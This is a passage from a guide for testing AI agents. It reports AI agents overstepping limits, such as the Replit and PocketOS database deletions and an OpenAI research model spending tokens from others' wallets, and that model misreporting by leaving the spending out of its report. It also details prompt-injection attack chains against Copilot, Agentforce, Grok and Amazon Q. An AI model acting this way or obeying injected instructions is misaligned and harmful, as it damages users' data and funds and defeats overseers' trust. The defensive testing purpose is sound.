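Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats, then adding what it finds to the text the model reads. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered that an outsider's email could get into that text and take control of the answer. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the finders' account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out the attack as a series of defences that failed. It went roughly as follows:

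1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like routine business. Microsoft had a filter to catch injected instructions, but the email addressed its instructions to the human reader and never mentioned AI, so the filter let it through.
2. The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot's search picks the email out as relevant. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many office topics, such as staff leave, and put the instructions in each section.
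3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information it has in front of it and puts it in a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. At this stage the attack already worked if the employee clicked on the link.
5. The researchers replaced the link with an image, which the browser tries to fetch without a click.
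6. The browser would load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any other address on request, so Microsoft's own service passed the data to the attacker.

The email also contained an instruction to the model not to mention it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen no sign of trouble beyond a broken image.

The attack could take anything in the text the model was reading, including the chat history and any emails or files Copilot had fetched. It couldn't reach documents the employee wasn't allowed to open. "Zero-click" is a fair description, but the employee had to ask Copilot something, and the search had to pick up the email. Ravia reports that the search picked up the long email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

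Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker's prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" in a working product. That slightly overstates the case, since only the researchers are known to have used it. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes a close predecessor, a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. The user had to click that link, so EchoLeak's real advance was working without a click.

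The most useful lesson for testers is that the researchers got past several defences. The filter would have blocked a crude injection, and a tester who stopped there would have missed the faults in the link removal and the list of approved domains. It is better to test each defence with the others switched off.

### SearchLeak and ReLeak

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, but the same product leaked again in 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that started with a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained a search query, and Copilot treated the query as instructions. When the victim clicked, Copilot searched the mailbox and put what it found in the address of an image. Microsoft's step for making such images harmless ran only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, an approved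 domain, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address.

Through SearchLeak, an attacker could have read emails, calendar entries, company files and one-time login codes for other services. Microsoft's severity scale rates a theft that needs a click as "important", but Microsoft rated this one "critical". The published CVSS scores also differ on whether a click is needed. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists a score of 6.5, with user interaction required, while STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists 7.5, with no user interaction. Microsoft may have revised the entry in between. Varonis' account makes it fairly clear that the victim has to click, so 6.5 looks like the better score. Microsoft probably rated the flaw critical because a single click exposed so much.

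*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026. They came from the EchoLeak team, by then part of Cato Networks, and none needed a click. As with EchoLeak, each began with an email that Copilot picked up while answering an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the data got out. One attack used Bing images again. Another had Copilot save a document with a link that contained confidential data, which Microsoft's background software later opened. In the third, Copilot ran code that broke out of its restricted environment and sent the data directly to an outside server.

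*Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an attack using saved documents in which the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document. A tester who stopped recording at the end of the chat would have missed the leak. According to Microsoft's documentation, the environment for running code had no network traffic in or out, and such assurances are worth testing. Cato's researchers also used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, so a defence that survives a few manual attempts may not survive a determined attacker.

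The CVSS score for the code attack rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Switching user interaction from "required" to "none" would produce that increase if scope is "changed" and only confidentiality is affected. If that was the change, the argument was probably about whether asking Copilot a question counts as user interaction. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although 8.6 is only "high" under CVSS.

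Bing was already on the list of approved image domains that Ravia published in 2025. Varonis used it in SearchLeak, which Microsoft had fixed by the time Varonis published in June 2026. That summer, Cato reported a version that needed no click. Teams retesting a repaired leak should therefore try other attacks that use the same route.

### ForcedLeak and SalesBleed

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build agents that work on their customer records and sales deals. Many of these companies have a Web-to-Lead form on their website, where anyone can register interest in buying something. The entry goes straight into the company's records, so a stranger's text ends up in a database that employees trust.

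Noma Security used this form in 2025 for an attack it called ForcedLeak. The form's description field holds tens of thousands of characters, enough for detailed hidden instructions. The agent followed them when an employee asked it to process the new entry. Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) reports that the researchers first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "orange", which showed that it would handle requests unrelated to sales. This is an easy first check, but an agent that refuses such questions might still obey an instruction that looks like sales work.

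Salesforce allowed data to go only to trusted domains, but the registration of one had expired, so an attacker could have bought it. SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise* lists email addresses, sales plans and historical records among the data at risk. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the vulnerability a CVSS score of 9.4. According to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce's fix stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. This blocked one way to leak data, but the agents could still read strangers' text and access private records.

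Other researchers soon found more leaks. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that Capsule Security extracted data from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio through public forms. Zenity Labs then reported another leak, SalesBleed, to Salesforce in June 2026. According to Poireault's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (2026), the instructions again arrived through the Web-to-Lead form, but the data left through domain name lookups, which Salesforce's check on addresses failed to stop. Zenity's demonstration asked for company names and deal sizes, but it could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical set-up includes people's contact details.

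The table compares the five cases. A few of the repair times are ranges because the exact date of the report is not public.

| Leak | What the victim had to do | Rating | Time to fix | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Critical; CVSS 9.3 (Microsoft) or 7.5 (NVD) | About 4 months | None |
| SearchLeak | Click on a link | Critical; CVSS 6.5 or 7.5 | About 5 weeks from reserving the flaw's public identifier to publishing it | None |
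| ReLeak | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Critical and CVSS 8.6 for the code attack; no confirmed public scores for the other two | 4 to 7 weeks for the code attack, 12 to 16 weeks for the others | None |
| ForcedLeak | Have the agent process a new sales entry | CVSS 9.4 | 6 weeks | None reported |
| SalesBleed | Nothing beyond the agent's normal work | None published | 7 to 11 weeks | None reported |

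The companies that found these leaks sell security products, so they have a reason to describe the leaks dramatically. But Microsoft and Salesforce fixed all five, which suggests the faults were real. No misuse is known, which is reassuring about the past, but this shouldn't lower the severity, because in each case at least one outside team had a working attack on a product in daily use for several weeks or months.

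### What "at scale" means

Testers often write that a leak works "at scale" without saying what they counted. A single EchoLeak email could leak only the data in Copilot's context while it answered one employee. But the attacker could send the same email to everyone at the company, from any address. And since Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, every company that used it was probably exposed until Microsoft fixed the flaw. Reddy and Gujral say more than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024, and Ravia's team knew of no setting that would have protected them.

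Researchers usually take very little data in a demonstration. Varonis' example attack took the subject line of one email. Even that can be serious if it contains a login code, but a report should list what the tester took separately from what an attacker could have reached.

For the shop, the difference depends on how the agent moves the data. If each customer record is 100 characters long, the whole table is 20 million characters, or about five million tokens, far more than a model would write in one email. If the agent has to copy out the records itself and manages 500 per email, the attacker needs 400 emails. At one a minute, that takes less than seven hours, so it could happen overnight. If the email tool can attach the result of a database query as a file, a single email may be enough.

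A useful figure for the report is therefore the number of people whose data an attacker could take before being noticed and stopped. It accounts for an attacker repeating the attack, which a count per email misses. The tester can also report a lower number if the shop has an alarm that goes off after the tenth strange query, provided the tester has checked that somebody responds to it.

Two breaches that didn't involve AI flaws show that attackers go after customer records in bulk. The Hacker News' *One Attacker Has Scraped Both Salesforce and ServiceNow Portals Since 2025* (2026) reports that one attacker used a single server for more than a year to collect records from badly configured customer portals in several industries. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) describes a break-in at Klue, whose software connects to its clients' sales records. The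 attacker got into the records of several clients, some of them security companies. When a supplier runs an agent for many customers, a tester should check whether one successful attack can expose more than one customer's data.

### How volume and sensitivity should move the rating

Sensitivity should usually count for more than volume. A single password, card number or hidden address is enough for a critical rating. Ordinary orders can be sensitive too, for example if the shop sells pregnancy tests. A less serious case is an agent that reveals another customer's first name and parcel status, but only to someone who already knows the order number. Microsoft's wording, read literally, could make this critical if it needs no click, but medium seems more sensible.

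The number of people exposed matters most when the attack needs a click. Lowering the severity of such a finding by one tier is reasonable if each click exposes one person, because the attacker has to fool every victim separately. It makes much less sense for the shop, where one click by an employee could expose 200,000 customers who had no chance to notice anything. A good rule would be to skip the reduction once the number of people exposed passes a fixed threshold.

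Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but 500 people has some precedent in American law. Health care organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA must report a breach affecting 500 or more people to the government within 60 days, but can report smaller ones once a year. In California, a company that has to notify more than 500 residents of a breach must also send a copy of the notice to the state's attorney general. The shop could rate any repeatable leak of more than 500 people's contact details as critical, whether or not it needs a click.

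### When a leak becomes a legal breach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no minimum number of people affected for a breach to be reportable. Under Article 33, an organisation that learns of a personal data breach must tell the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. It doesn't have to if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires it to tell the people affected as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so a team should check which version is in force.

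A finding is a breach only if something has happened to personal data, for example if someone saw it without permission. If a tester extracts only marker records from a copy of the shop's system, no real person's data has been exposed and the shop has nothing to report. If the tester finds the same weakness after the release, the shop has to work out whether anyone has already used it. The 72 hours for reporting a breach start when the shop becomes aware of it, which regulators take to mean being reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised.

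To find out what leaked, the shop needs records of which customers the agent looked up, what it sent and where. The notice should include the approximate number of people and records affected, if possible. The shop can send details later, but without logs it may have to assume that every customer was affected and write to all 200,000. Testing for leaks therefore includes checking that the shop could get this information from its logs. The tester can extract a few markers, then ask a colleague to work out from the logs alone which ones were taken.

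This is harder when another company runs the agent on the shop's behalf. The shop normally remains responsible for notifying the authority, and the supplier must tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. Before release, the shop should find out whether it can get the supplier's logs within three days.

### Memorised data and system prompts

A model can leak memorised data even if it has no tools. To test a model trained on old support emails, the shop can plant markers in the emails before training and hold back a second set of similar markers. The tester then gives the model the beginning of each marker and asks it to continue. If the model completes the markers from training much more often than those it never saw, it has memorised them.

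Microsoft rates such leaks as important at most, and only when the training data is confidential. It rates the rest as moderate or low. It also requires that an attacker could be sufficiently confident that the recovered data is accurate. Microsoft doesn't explain why it caps these leaks below critical, but there are reasonable arguments for doing so. The attacker often can't choose whose data comes out, and the data may be years old, while a hijacked database tool returns current records on request. On the other hand, a memorised record is hard to remove without retraining the model. If the tester can reliably recover a medical detail or a hidden address, the shop should treat the finding as critical, even though Microsoft's scale would rate it lower.

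Microsoft's scale also caps the rating at important when a prompt extracts what other users have typed into a model, and this cap is harder to justify. A message that a customer sent to the shop's agent yesterday is current data and may include a home address. The scale rates a zero-click injection that sends the message to an attacker as critical, but it rates a prompt that gets the model to reveal the same message no higher than important. The customer loses the same data either way, so it seems better to give both the same rating.

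Revealing the system prompt is usually much less serious. Microsoft doesn't count this as a vulnerability, which is more sensible than Dreadnode's critical rating when the prompt contains only instructions, because it exposes no personal data. If the shop has put a database password or a customer's details in the prompt, the tester should report that exposure and rate it accordingly. An ordinary prompt may still help an attacker by listing the agent's tools, so testers should check it for ways to get data out that they have missed.

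## Testing for hijacked email, file and payment tools

The stranger could just as easily write an email telling the shop's agent to delete files or pay refunds as to send out the customer list. To find out how much damage such instructions could cause, the tester first needs a list of everything the agent can do.

### Listing and ranking the tools

OWASP treats the lack of a complete tool list as a risk, because a company can't restrict tools it has overlooked. The tool descriptions that the shop's software gives the model are a good start, but they cover only what each tool is for. The tester should also check what the account behind each tool can do. If the order lookup passes on any database query the model writes, and its account can delete rows, the model can use it to delete data.

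AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security notice from Amazon's cloud business, concerns coding assistants that could run the commands "find", "grep" and "echo" without asking the user first. People use these commands to search files and print text, but "find" can also delete the files it finds or start another program.

The tester can then rank the tools by reach, reversibility and authority. Reach is how many people, files or pounds a tool can affect before somebody stops it. Reversibility is whether the shop can undo what the tool did. Authority is whose permission the tool acts under, and what other people and systems will do because they trust it.

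| Tool | Reach | Can the shop undo it? | Authority | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Any address, as many messages as the agent can write | No | Writes in the shop's name | 1 |
| Pay refunds | Any order, and perhaps any bank account | Sometimes, if staff notice before the money moves on | Spends the shop's money with no second approval | 2 |
| Delete files | The whole file store | Yes, if a separate backup exists and works | Acts as the owner of the files | 3 |
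| Query records | 200,000 customers | Nothing to undo until the data leaves | Reads everything the shop holds on its customers | 4 alone, 1 together with email |

Authority is the easiest of these to underestimate, because some of it isn't listed in any set of permissions. If the shop's warehouse sends out a replacement whenever it gets a request from the support address, the agent can give away stock through its email tool, even though it has no access to the warehouse's system.

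The table ranks the tools by reversibility first, then uses reach and authority to separate tools that are about equally reversible. It doesn't add up points for all three, because a tool that does a little permanent harm could then score the same as one that does a lot of harm the shop can repair in an hour. Reach is also the easiest property to change later, often by lowering a limit.

A tool's authority can depend on a setting. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Researchers at Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake a user's click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high by default, but critical for anyone who had switched on "Act without asking" mode. It makes sense to rank each tool under the loosest setting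 its users can choose.

### Why access checks miss a hijacked agent

When the shop's agent requests a refund, the payment software checks that the request carries a valid key, that the key permits refunds and that the order exists. A request caused by a stranger's email still passes every check, because the key is genuine and the shop gave the agent permission to pay refunds.

The checks confirm that the agent sent the refund request, but they don't establish whether the shop's instructions or the stranger's email led to it. The model reads both together, and the request carries no label showing which one it came from.

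Monitoring software can also miss a hijacked agent. A thief with a stolen password may leave signs such as failed logins or a connection from an unusual country, but a hijacked agent connects from its normal server and carries out its usual kinds of task. One false refund of £40 therefore looks like any other.

For each tool, the tester should therefore find out which facts the checks rely on and whether an outsider could have written them. For example, a rule that the shop refunds only missing parcels gives little protection if the agent takes the customer's word that the parcel is missing. It gives more if the payment software looks up the courier's delivery status itself, because the customer can't edit that.

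### Email: a connector that copied every message

Many agents get their tools from connectors built to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. In 2025, the security company Koi discovered that one of these connectors, postmark-mcp, was secretly copying an outside address on every email it sent. A developer unconnected to Postmark, an email delivery service, had taken the company's code and added one line that put the address in the blind copy field. The developer then published the result, under a name that suggested it came from Postmark, on npm, a public library of software packages.

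The attack didn't require fooling a model. The agent asked the tool to email a customer, the customer got the email, and the tool reported success. The extra recipient appeared only in the outgoing messages, so a tester who read only the agent's requests would have found nothing wrong.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the version with the extra line to 17 September. By these dates, the clean period lasted only about two days, although Koi emphasizes that the 15 clean versions had won users' trust.

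Emails were stolen, but the number is unknown. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day by assuming that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, or 300 organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi admits that these figures are guesses, and the true number could be far lower because automated systems also download packages from npm.

Postmark confirmed that the package contained the extra line and said the company had no connection with the package. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed.

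The shop's tester should have the agent send ordinary emails to a test mailbox and compare every recipient, including hidden ones, with the recipients the agent specified. This test is worth repeating whenever a connector changes, since postmark-mcp would have passed it in every version before 1.0.16. The leak tests already check whether an incoming email can determine the recipient of an outgoing one, but the tester should also check whether it can determine the wording. An attacker who controls the wording can send the shop's customers a false payment link from the shop's real address, without stealing any data first.

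### Deletion: the tampered Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), a hacker submitted a change to the extension's public code on 13 July 2025, and four days later Amazon released a version containing the hacker's instructions. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all versions.

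404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* quotes the planted prompt, which instructed the assistant to return the computer to a "near-factory state" and delete the user's files and cloud resources. The hacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's poor security, and claimed to have had enough access to do much more damage.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to an access token with wider permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add code that went into the next release automatically. AWS replaced the token, withdrew the bad version and released a clean one. AWS also found that a syntax error had stopped the planted code from running, so no customer lost anything. The reporter McLaughlin criticized how AWS handled the disclosure, writing that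 if the hacker had wanted to test whether Amazon would own up, Amazon had failed.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) lists the flaw at 4.0 under CVSS version 3 and 5.1 under version 4.0, both medium. The shop's file deletion scored at least 8.1. The lower scores are fair for code that can't run, but they don't reflect that the attacker got deletion instructions into an official release, where a typing mistake kept them from reaching the assistant.

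A tester who found something similar before release could correct the mistake in a copy and run that copy on a disposable machine. If the assistant deleted the files, the finding would be critical. If it refused, the team would still need to fix the way outsiders' code got into the release, but it would have evidence for a lower rating. It is unclear from AWS's account which would have happened.

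For the shop, the tester should check who can change the agent's standing instructions, because an attacker who can edit those doesn't need to hide anything in an email. The tester should also check whether the agent's account can delete the backups along with the files, then restore a deleted folder and time how long it takes. Many teams have never tried to restore their backups, so "reversible" in the ranking table is a guess until someone has tested it.

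### Payments: the Grok wallet

The clearest case of an attacker getting money out of an agent involved Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, and Bankr, a service that moves cryptocurrency on written instructions. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* give broadly the same account:

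1. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that deals with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account had one, which nobody at Grok's developer managed.
2. A membership token in the wallet unlocked wider powers to transfer money.
3. The attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply, and the translation was an instruction to Bankr to send 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker.
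4. Bankr saw a payment instruction from the account that controlled the wallet and carried it out on 4 May 2026.

The attacker deleted the original post, so the exact wording of the prompt is uncertain. Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives the same range. Bankr's founder said about 80 percent of the money came back, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 in dispute. A group representing DRB holders said the attacker offered to return the money only after they found out who he was.

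BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave the membership token to the wallet as a gift, while CryptoSlate reports that the token was already there and the attacker noticed it. The difference matters for the rating. If a gift could unlock the transfer powers, a stranger could raise the agent's permissions before using them, which would deserve a separate finding.

Grok translated a message and Bankr obeyed the account that owned the wallet. Each program behaved normally on its own, so testers would have had to run the two together to find the weakness. An earlier version of Bankr ignored replies from Grok to prevent this, but the developers lost that rule when they rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stricter block and pointed users to other controls, including a switch that stops replies on X from triggering payments. A team that rewrites an agent should rerun all its old attack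 tests, including those for weaknesses it fixed long ago.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found similar attacks on websites, which used hidden text meant to make visiting agents pay in cryptocurrency. This is evidence of attempts, not of a real loss like the one in the Grok case.

The shop's refund tool is safer than Grok's wallet if it can only return money to the card that paid for the order. An attacker would then have to buy something first, and could gain at most the price of the goods. If the tool accepts any bank account number, the only limits are the ones the shop has set. A limit on each refund isn't enough, because with a cap of £100 and one refund a minute, an attacker could take £48,000 in eight hours overnight. The tester should try many small refunds as well as one large one.

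### Accidents with the same result

Agents have also deleted data and moved money with no attacker involved. Windows Central reported that in late 2025 a user asked Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, to clear a server's cache, and it wiped the computer's entire D: drive. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the user had switched on "Turbo mode". OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes the user as a photographer, not a developer, and the loss as irreversible.

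In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the agent wrote that it had broken explicit instructions and had panicked over empty query results. Those replies are weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has done. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones, better ways to restore old versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025).

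The worst of the well-documented deletions happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its login details, then sent a command to the live system that deleted the company's database and backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy. The same article describes a payment accident in which an agent told to close one trading position moved about 1,446 USDT (roughly $1,446) into another of the user's accounts. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* mentions a more expensive accident, in which a bot misread a transfer request and sent a stranger tokens worth $250,000.

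It is hard to tell how common these accidents are. Halamish and Tokarev, of the data security company Cyera, collected public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and counted 188 harmful incidents with no outside attacker, including 65 cases of deletion and 19 of financial harm. The numbers are rough, since their three main categories add up to 218 rather than 188, and a language model did the first round of sorting. They found a sharp rise from December 2025, which probably reflects both wider use of coding agents and more reporting. New cases keep appearing, such as the one Tom's Hardware reported in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

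### Whether an accident should be rated critical

The main argument against rating accidents as critical is that no one is picking the most valuable target and trying again after every failure, as an attacker would. Severity scales also assume an attacker. CVSS scores, for instance, depend partly on where the attacker is and what access the attacker needs, and neither applies when a tool misreads a request to clear a cache.

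But an agent in daily use has many chances to go wrong. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 emails a day and deletes the wrong folder once in every 100,000. The chance of at least one wrong deletion in a year is about 97 percent. A test of 1,000 emails would miss the problem 99 times out of 100, so a clean result is weak evidence that the agent is free of accidents this rare. The tester has to judge the risk more by what the tool is able to do.

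If the agent can wipe the live database by mistake, an attacker who gets an instruction past the model can probably make it do the same. The accident has already shown that the damage is possible, leaving only the question of how easily an outsider could cause it on purpose.

OWASP's tool misuse category covers both causes. In one of its scenarios, an agent either misinterprets a request or follows an injected instruction, then uses its legitimate permissions to destroy data. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* argues that OWASP's older guide and Microsoft's list of agent failures mostly assume an attacker, and that Microsoft understates the harm a well-meaning agent can do. The criticism seems fair for those two documents, but less so for OWASP's newer work.

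Another objection, that these accidents are the user's fault, has little to do with their severity. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that after the PocketOS deletion, the founder held the makers of the coding tool and the model responsible, while many people online blamed him. The car rental firms lost their bookings whoever was to blame. Blame does matter for deciding who should pay and who should change their product.

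On balance, an accident should count as critical if an ordinary request can cause a permanent loss far beyond what was asked, and nothing outside the model would stop it. The Antigravity and PocketOS deletions qualify. The USDT transfer doesn't, because the money stayed in the user's own accounts. The report should still record whether the cause was an attack or an accident, because the team will need different tests to check the repair. For example, blocking hidden instructions in emails won't stop an agent from misreading a legitimate instruction.

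### What Google's bounty pays for

Google's bounty programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, is narrower. It pays outsiders for reporting attacks, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that alignment problems are out of scope. The programme would probably not pay a user for reporting that Antigravity had wiped their drive by mistake.

The top category, "rogue actions", covers attacks that change a victim's account or data. SQ Magazine's example is making an AI system unlock a smart home device. The table shows the maximum payments at launch.

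| Result of the attack | Flagship products, such as Search and Gemini | Standard products, such as AI Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue action | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Leak of sensitive data | $15,000 | $15,000 |

Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* adds that bonuses for exceptional reports can bring the total to $30,000. These are the launch figures and may have changed. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes large changes to the Android and Chrome programmes in spring 2026, so anyone planning to report a flaw should check the current rules.

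Google hasn't explained in detail why it pays more for actions, but there are plausible reasons. Gemini and Workspace, Google's office software, can act on accounts that people use for much of their lives, so a hijacked action there can do many kinds of harm, including leaking data. In SQ Magazine's example of a data leak, Gemini summarises a user's private emails and sends them to someone, which requires an action. But the extra payment is a modest $5,000 and applies only to flagship products, so it would be a stretch to conclude that Google considers every hijacked tool worse than every leak.

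Bounty payments are generally a poor guide to severity. Google pays at most $5,000 for a report of model theft, which can be rated critical on Microsoft's scale. A bounty also reflects what a company wants researchers to spend time on and how many reports it can handle.

SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are out of scope for Google's reward programme, but SQ Magazine lists injections embedded in web content among the programme's targets. The most likely explanation is that Google pays for what an injection achieves, not for the injection itself. An email that made Gemini delete the user's calendar could therefore earn the top reward, while one that only made it write a rude summary would earn nothing.

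Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often part of how a feature works and needs protection instead. The shop's refund tool fits the second description because its purpose is to pay refunds. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, AI reports used to fall under the abuse programme. The AI programme now lists rewards for both kinds in one table, so researchers no longer have to argue about which kind a hijacked tool is.

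### A safe test of the shop's agent

A test of these tools has to let the agent complete harmful actions, because a tester who blocks the refund never learns whether it would have gone through. The tester can reuse the copy of the shop from the leak tests, as long as the copy has its own accounts and its agent has the same model, instructions, tools and permissions as the real one. If the permissions differ, the tester can learn little about the real system from the results.

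Each tool then needs to be set up so that its actions do no real harm. Outgoing email goes to a server that stores messages without delivering them. Refunds go through the payment provider's test mode, which uses fake money. The agent works on a copy of the file store that the tester can restore after every attempt. The tester should also clear any memory the agent keeps, so that one attempt doesn't affect the next.

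Fake money isn't enough to make a test safe if the agent can still reach the internet. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an OpenAI research model that had to get a trading app running on a test version of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The model needed test tokens to pay the fees. When it couldn't get any, it wrote a script to check 362 wallets whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens and spent them. The tokens had almost no value, but they belonged to someone else.

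The company's logs show that the model had considered whether it had permission, then treated the public phrase and the low value of the tokens as enough reason to go ahead, so this was neither an attack nor a simple misreading. OpenAI now keeps models off the internet in similar tests. The shop should do the same by allowing its copy to connect only to the fake mail server, the payment test mode and the model itself.

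The model also left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found it only in an audit three months later, so a tester can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. The copy should record every tool call, what each tool received and what changed as a result. In the postmark-mcp case, the email that went out differed from the agent's request, so a record of the request alone wouldn't have shown the change.

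Before each attempt, the tester writes down the exact result that would count as a finding, such as a £40 refund to a particular test card, the deletion of a named folder or an email to an address the tester owns. A call counts only if the tool carries it out. The table shows how this rule applies to refunds.

| What the records show | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The agent tells the customer it has paid a refund, but made no tool call | Not a payment finding, though the false promise may be a problem of its own |
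| The agent requests the refund and the payment software rejects it | Not a finding, but worth noting that the model obeyed the stranger |
| The refund waits for an employee to approve it | A finding only if an employee working normally approves it, rated as an attack that needs a click |
| The fake money moves | A finding |
| The agent's reply refuses the refund, but the fake money moves | A finding, and a warning that staff can't trust the agent's replies |

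It is better to count rejected refunds separately from paid ones, though some testers will find this rule too strict because a rejected refund may be only one configuration mistake away from a paid one. Counting rejected calls as hijacked payments ignores a control that worked, and the shop's developers will soon stop believing the critical label. The rejected calls are useful later for measuring how often the model follows an attacker's instructions.

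The tester should also send the same emails without the hidden instruction. If the agent still pays the refund, the attack wasn't the cause. Ordinary but awkward requests are also worth trying, such as a customer asking the shop to "delete everything you have on me" when the relevant folder also holds other customers' files. The PocketOS agent went wrong after a login problem, and the Replit agent's replies mentioned empty query results, so the tester should deliberately cause empty query results and login problems, such as a password that expires halfway through a task.

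Test mode may lack the live system's fraud checks and spending limits, so a refund that works in testing could fail in real use. If the finance team agrees, the tester can check this with a single £1 refund on an order the shop has placed with itself.

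## Testing for illegal content

The tests for leaks and hijacked tools could use harmless substitutes, such as an invented customer or fake money. Some illegal content has no harmless substitute, because a fake is illegal too. In the UK, for example, it is a crime to make a sexual image of a child even if it is computer-generated. Testers therefore have to know which outputs are illegal before they prompt a model.

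### Three classes of content

Test reports often list everything a model shouldn't have produced under "harmful content". It helps to split this into three classes.

| Class | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful to make or hold | A sexual image of a child | Making or keeping the output is an offence |
| Lawful, but helps a crime | A convincing message that pretends to come from a bank | Somebody could use it for fraud |
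| Against company policy only | A rude poem about a late parcel | The company doesn't want its name on it |

What counts as illegal content depends on the country. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, but the US Constitution generally protects it. Laws on fake nude pictures of adults also differ. The main US federal law on them, the Take It Down Act of 2025, punishes people who publish such a picture without consent or threaten to. UK law also covers people who create or request one. PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026), a law firm's guide, dates the newest UK offences on intimate images to 6 February and 29 June 2026.

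What counts as illegal content can also change from one day to the next. According to the solicitors JD Spicer Zeb, new UK offences covering several kinds of pornography apply to anyone who still has the material on or after 6 November 2026, whenever they saved it. A team that had kept such pictures from an old test would need to delete them before that date. The invented shop should therefore record which countries' laws it is testing against and when it last checked them.

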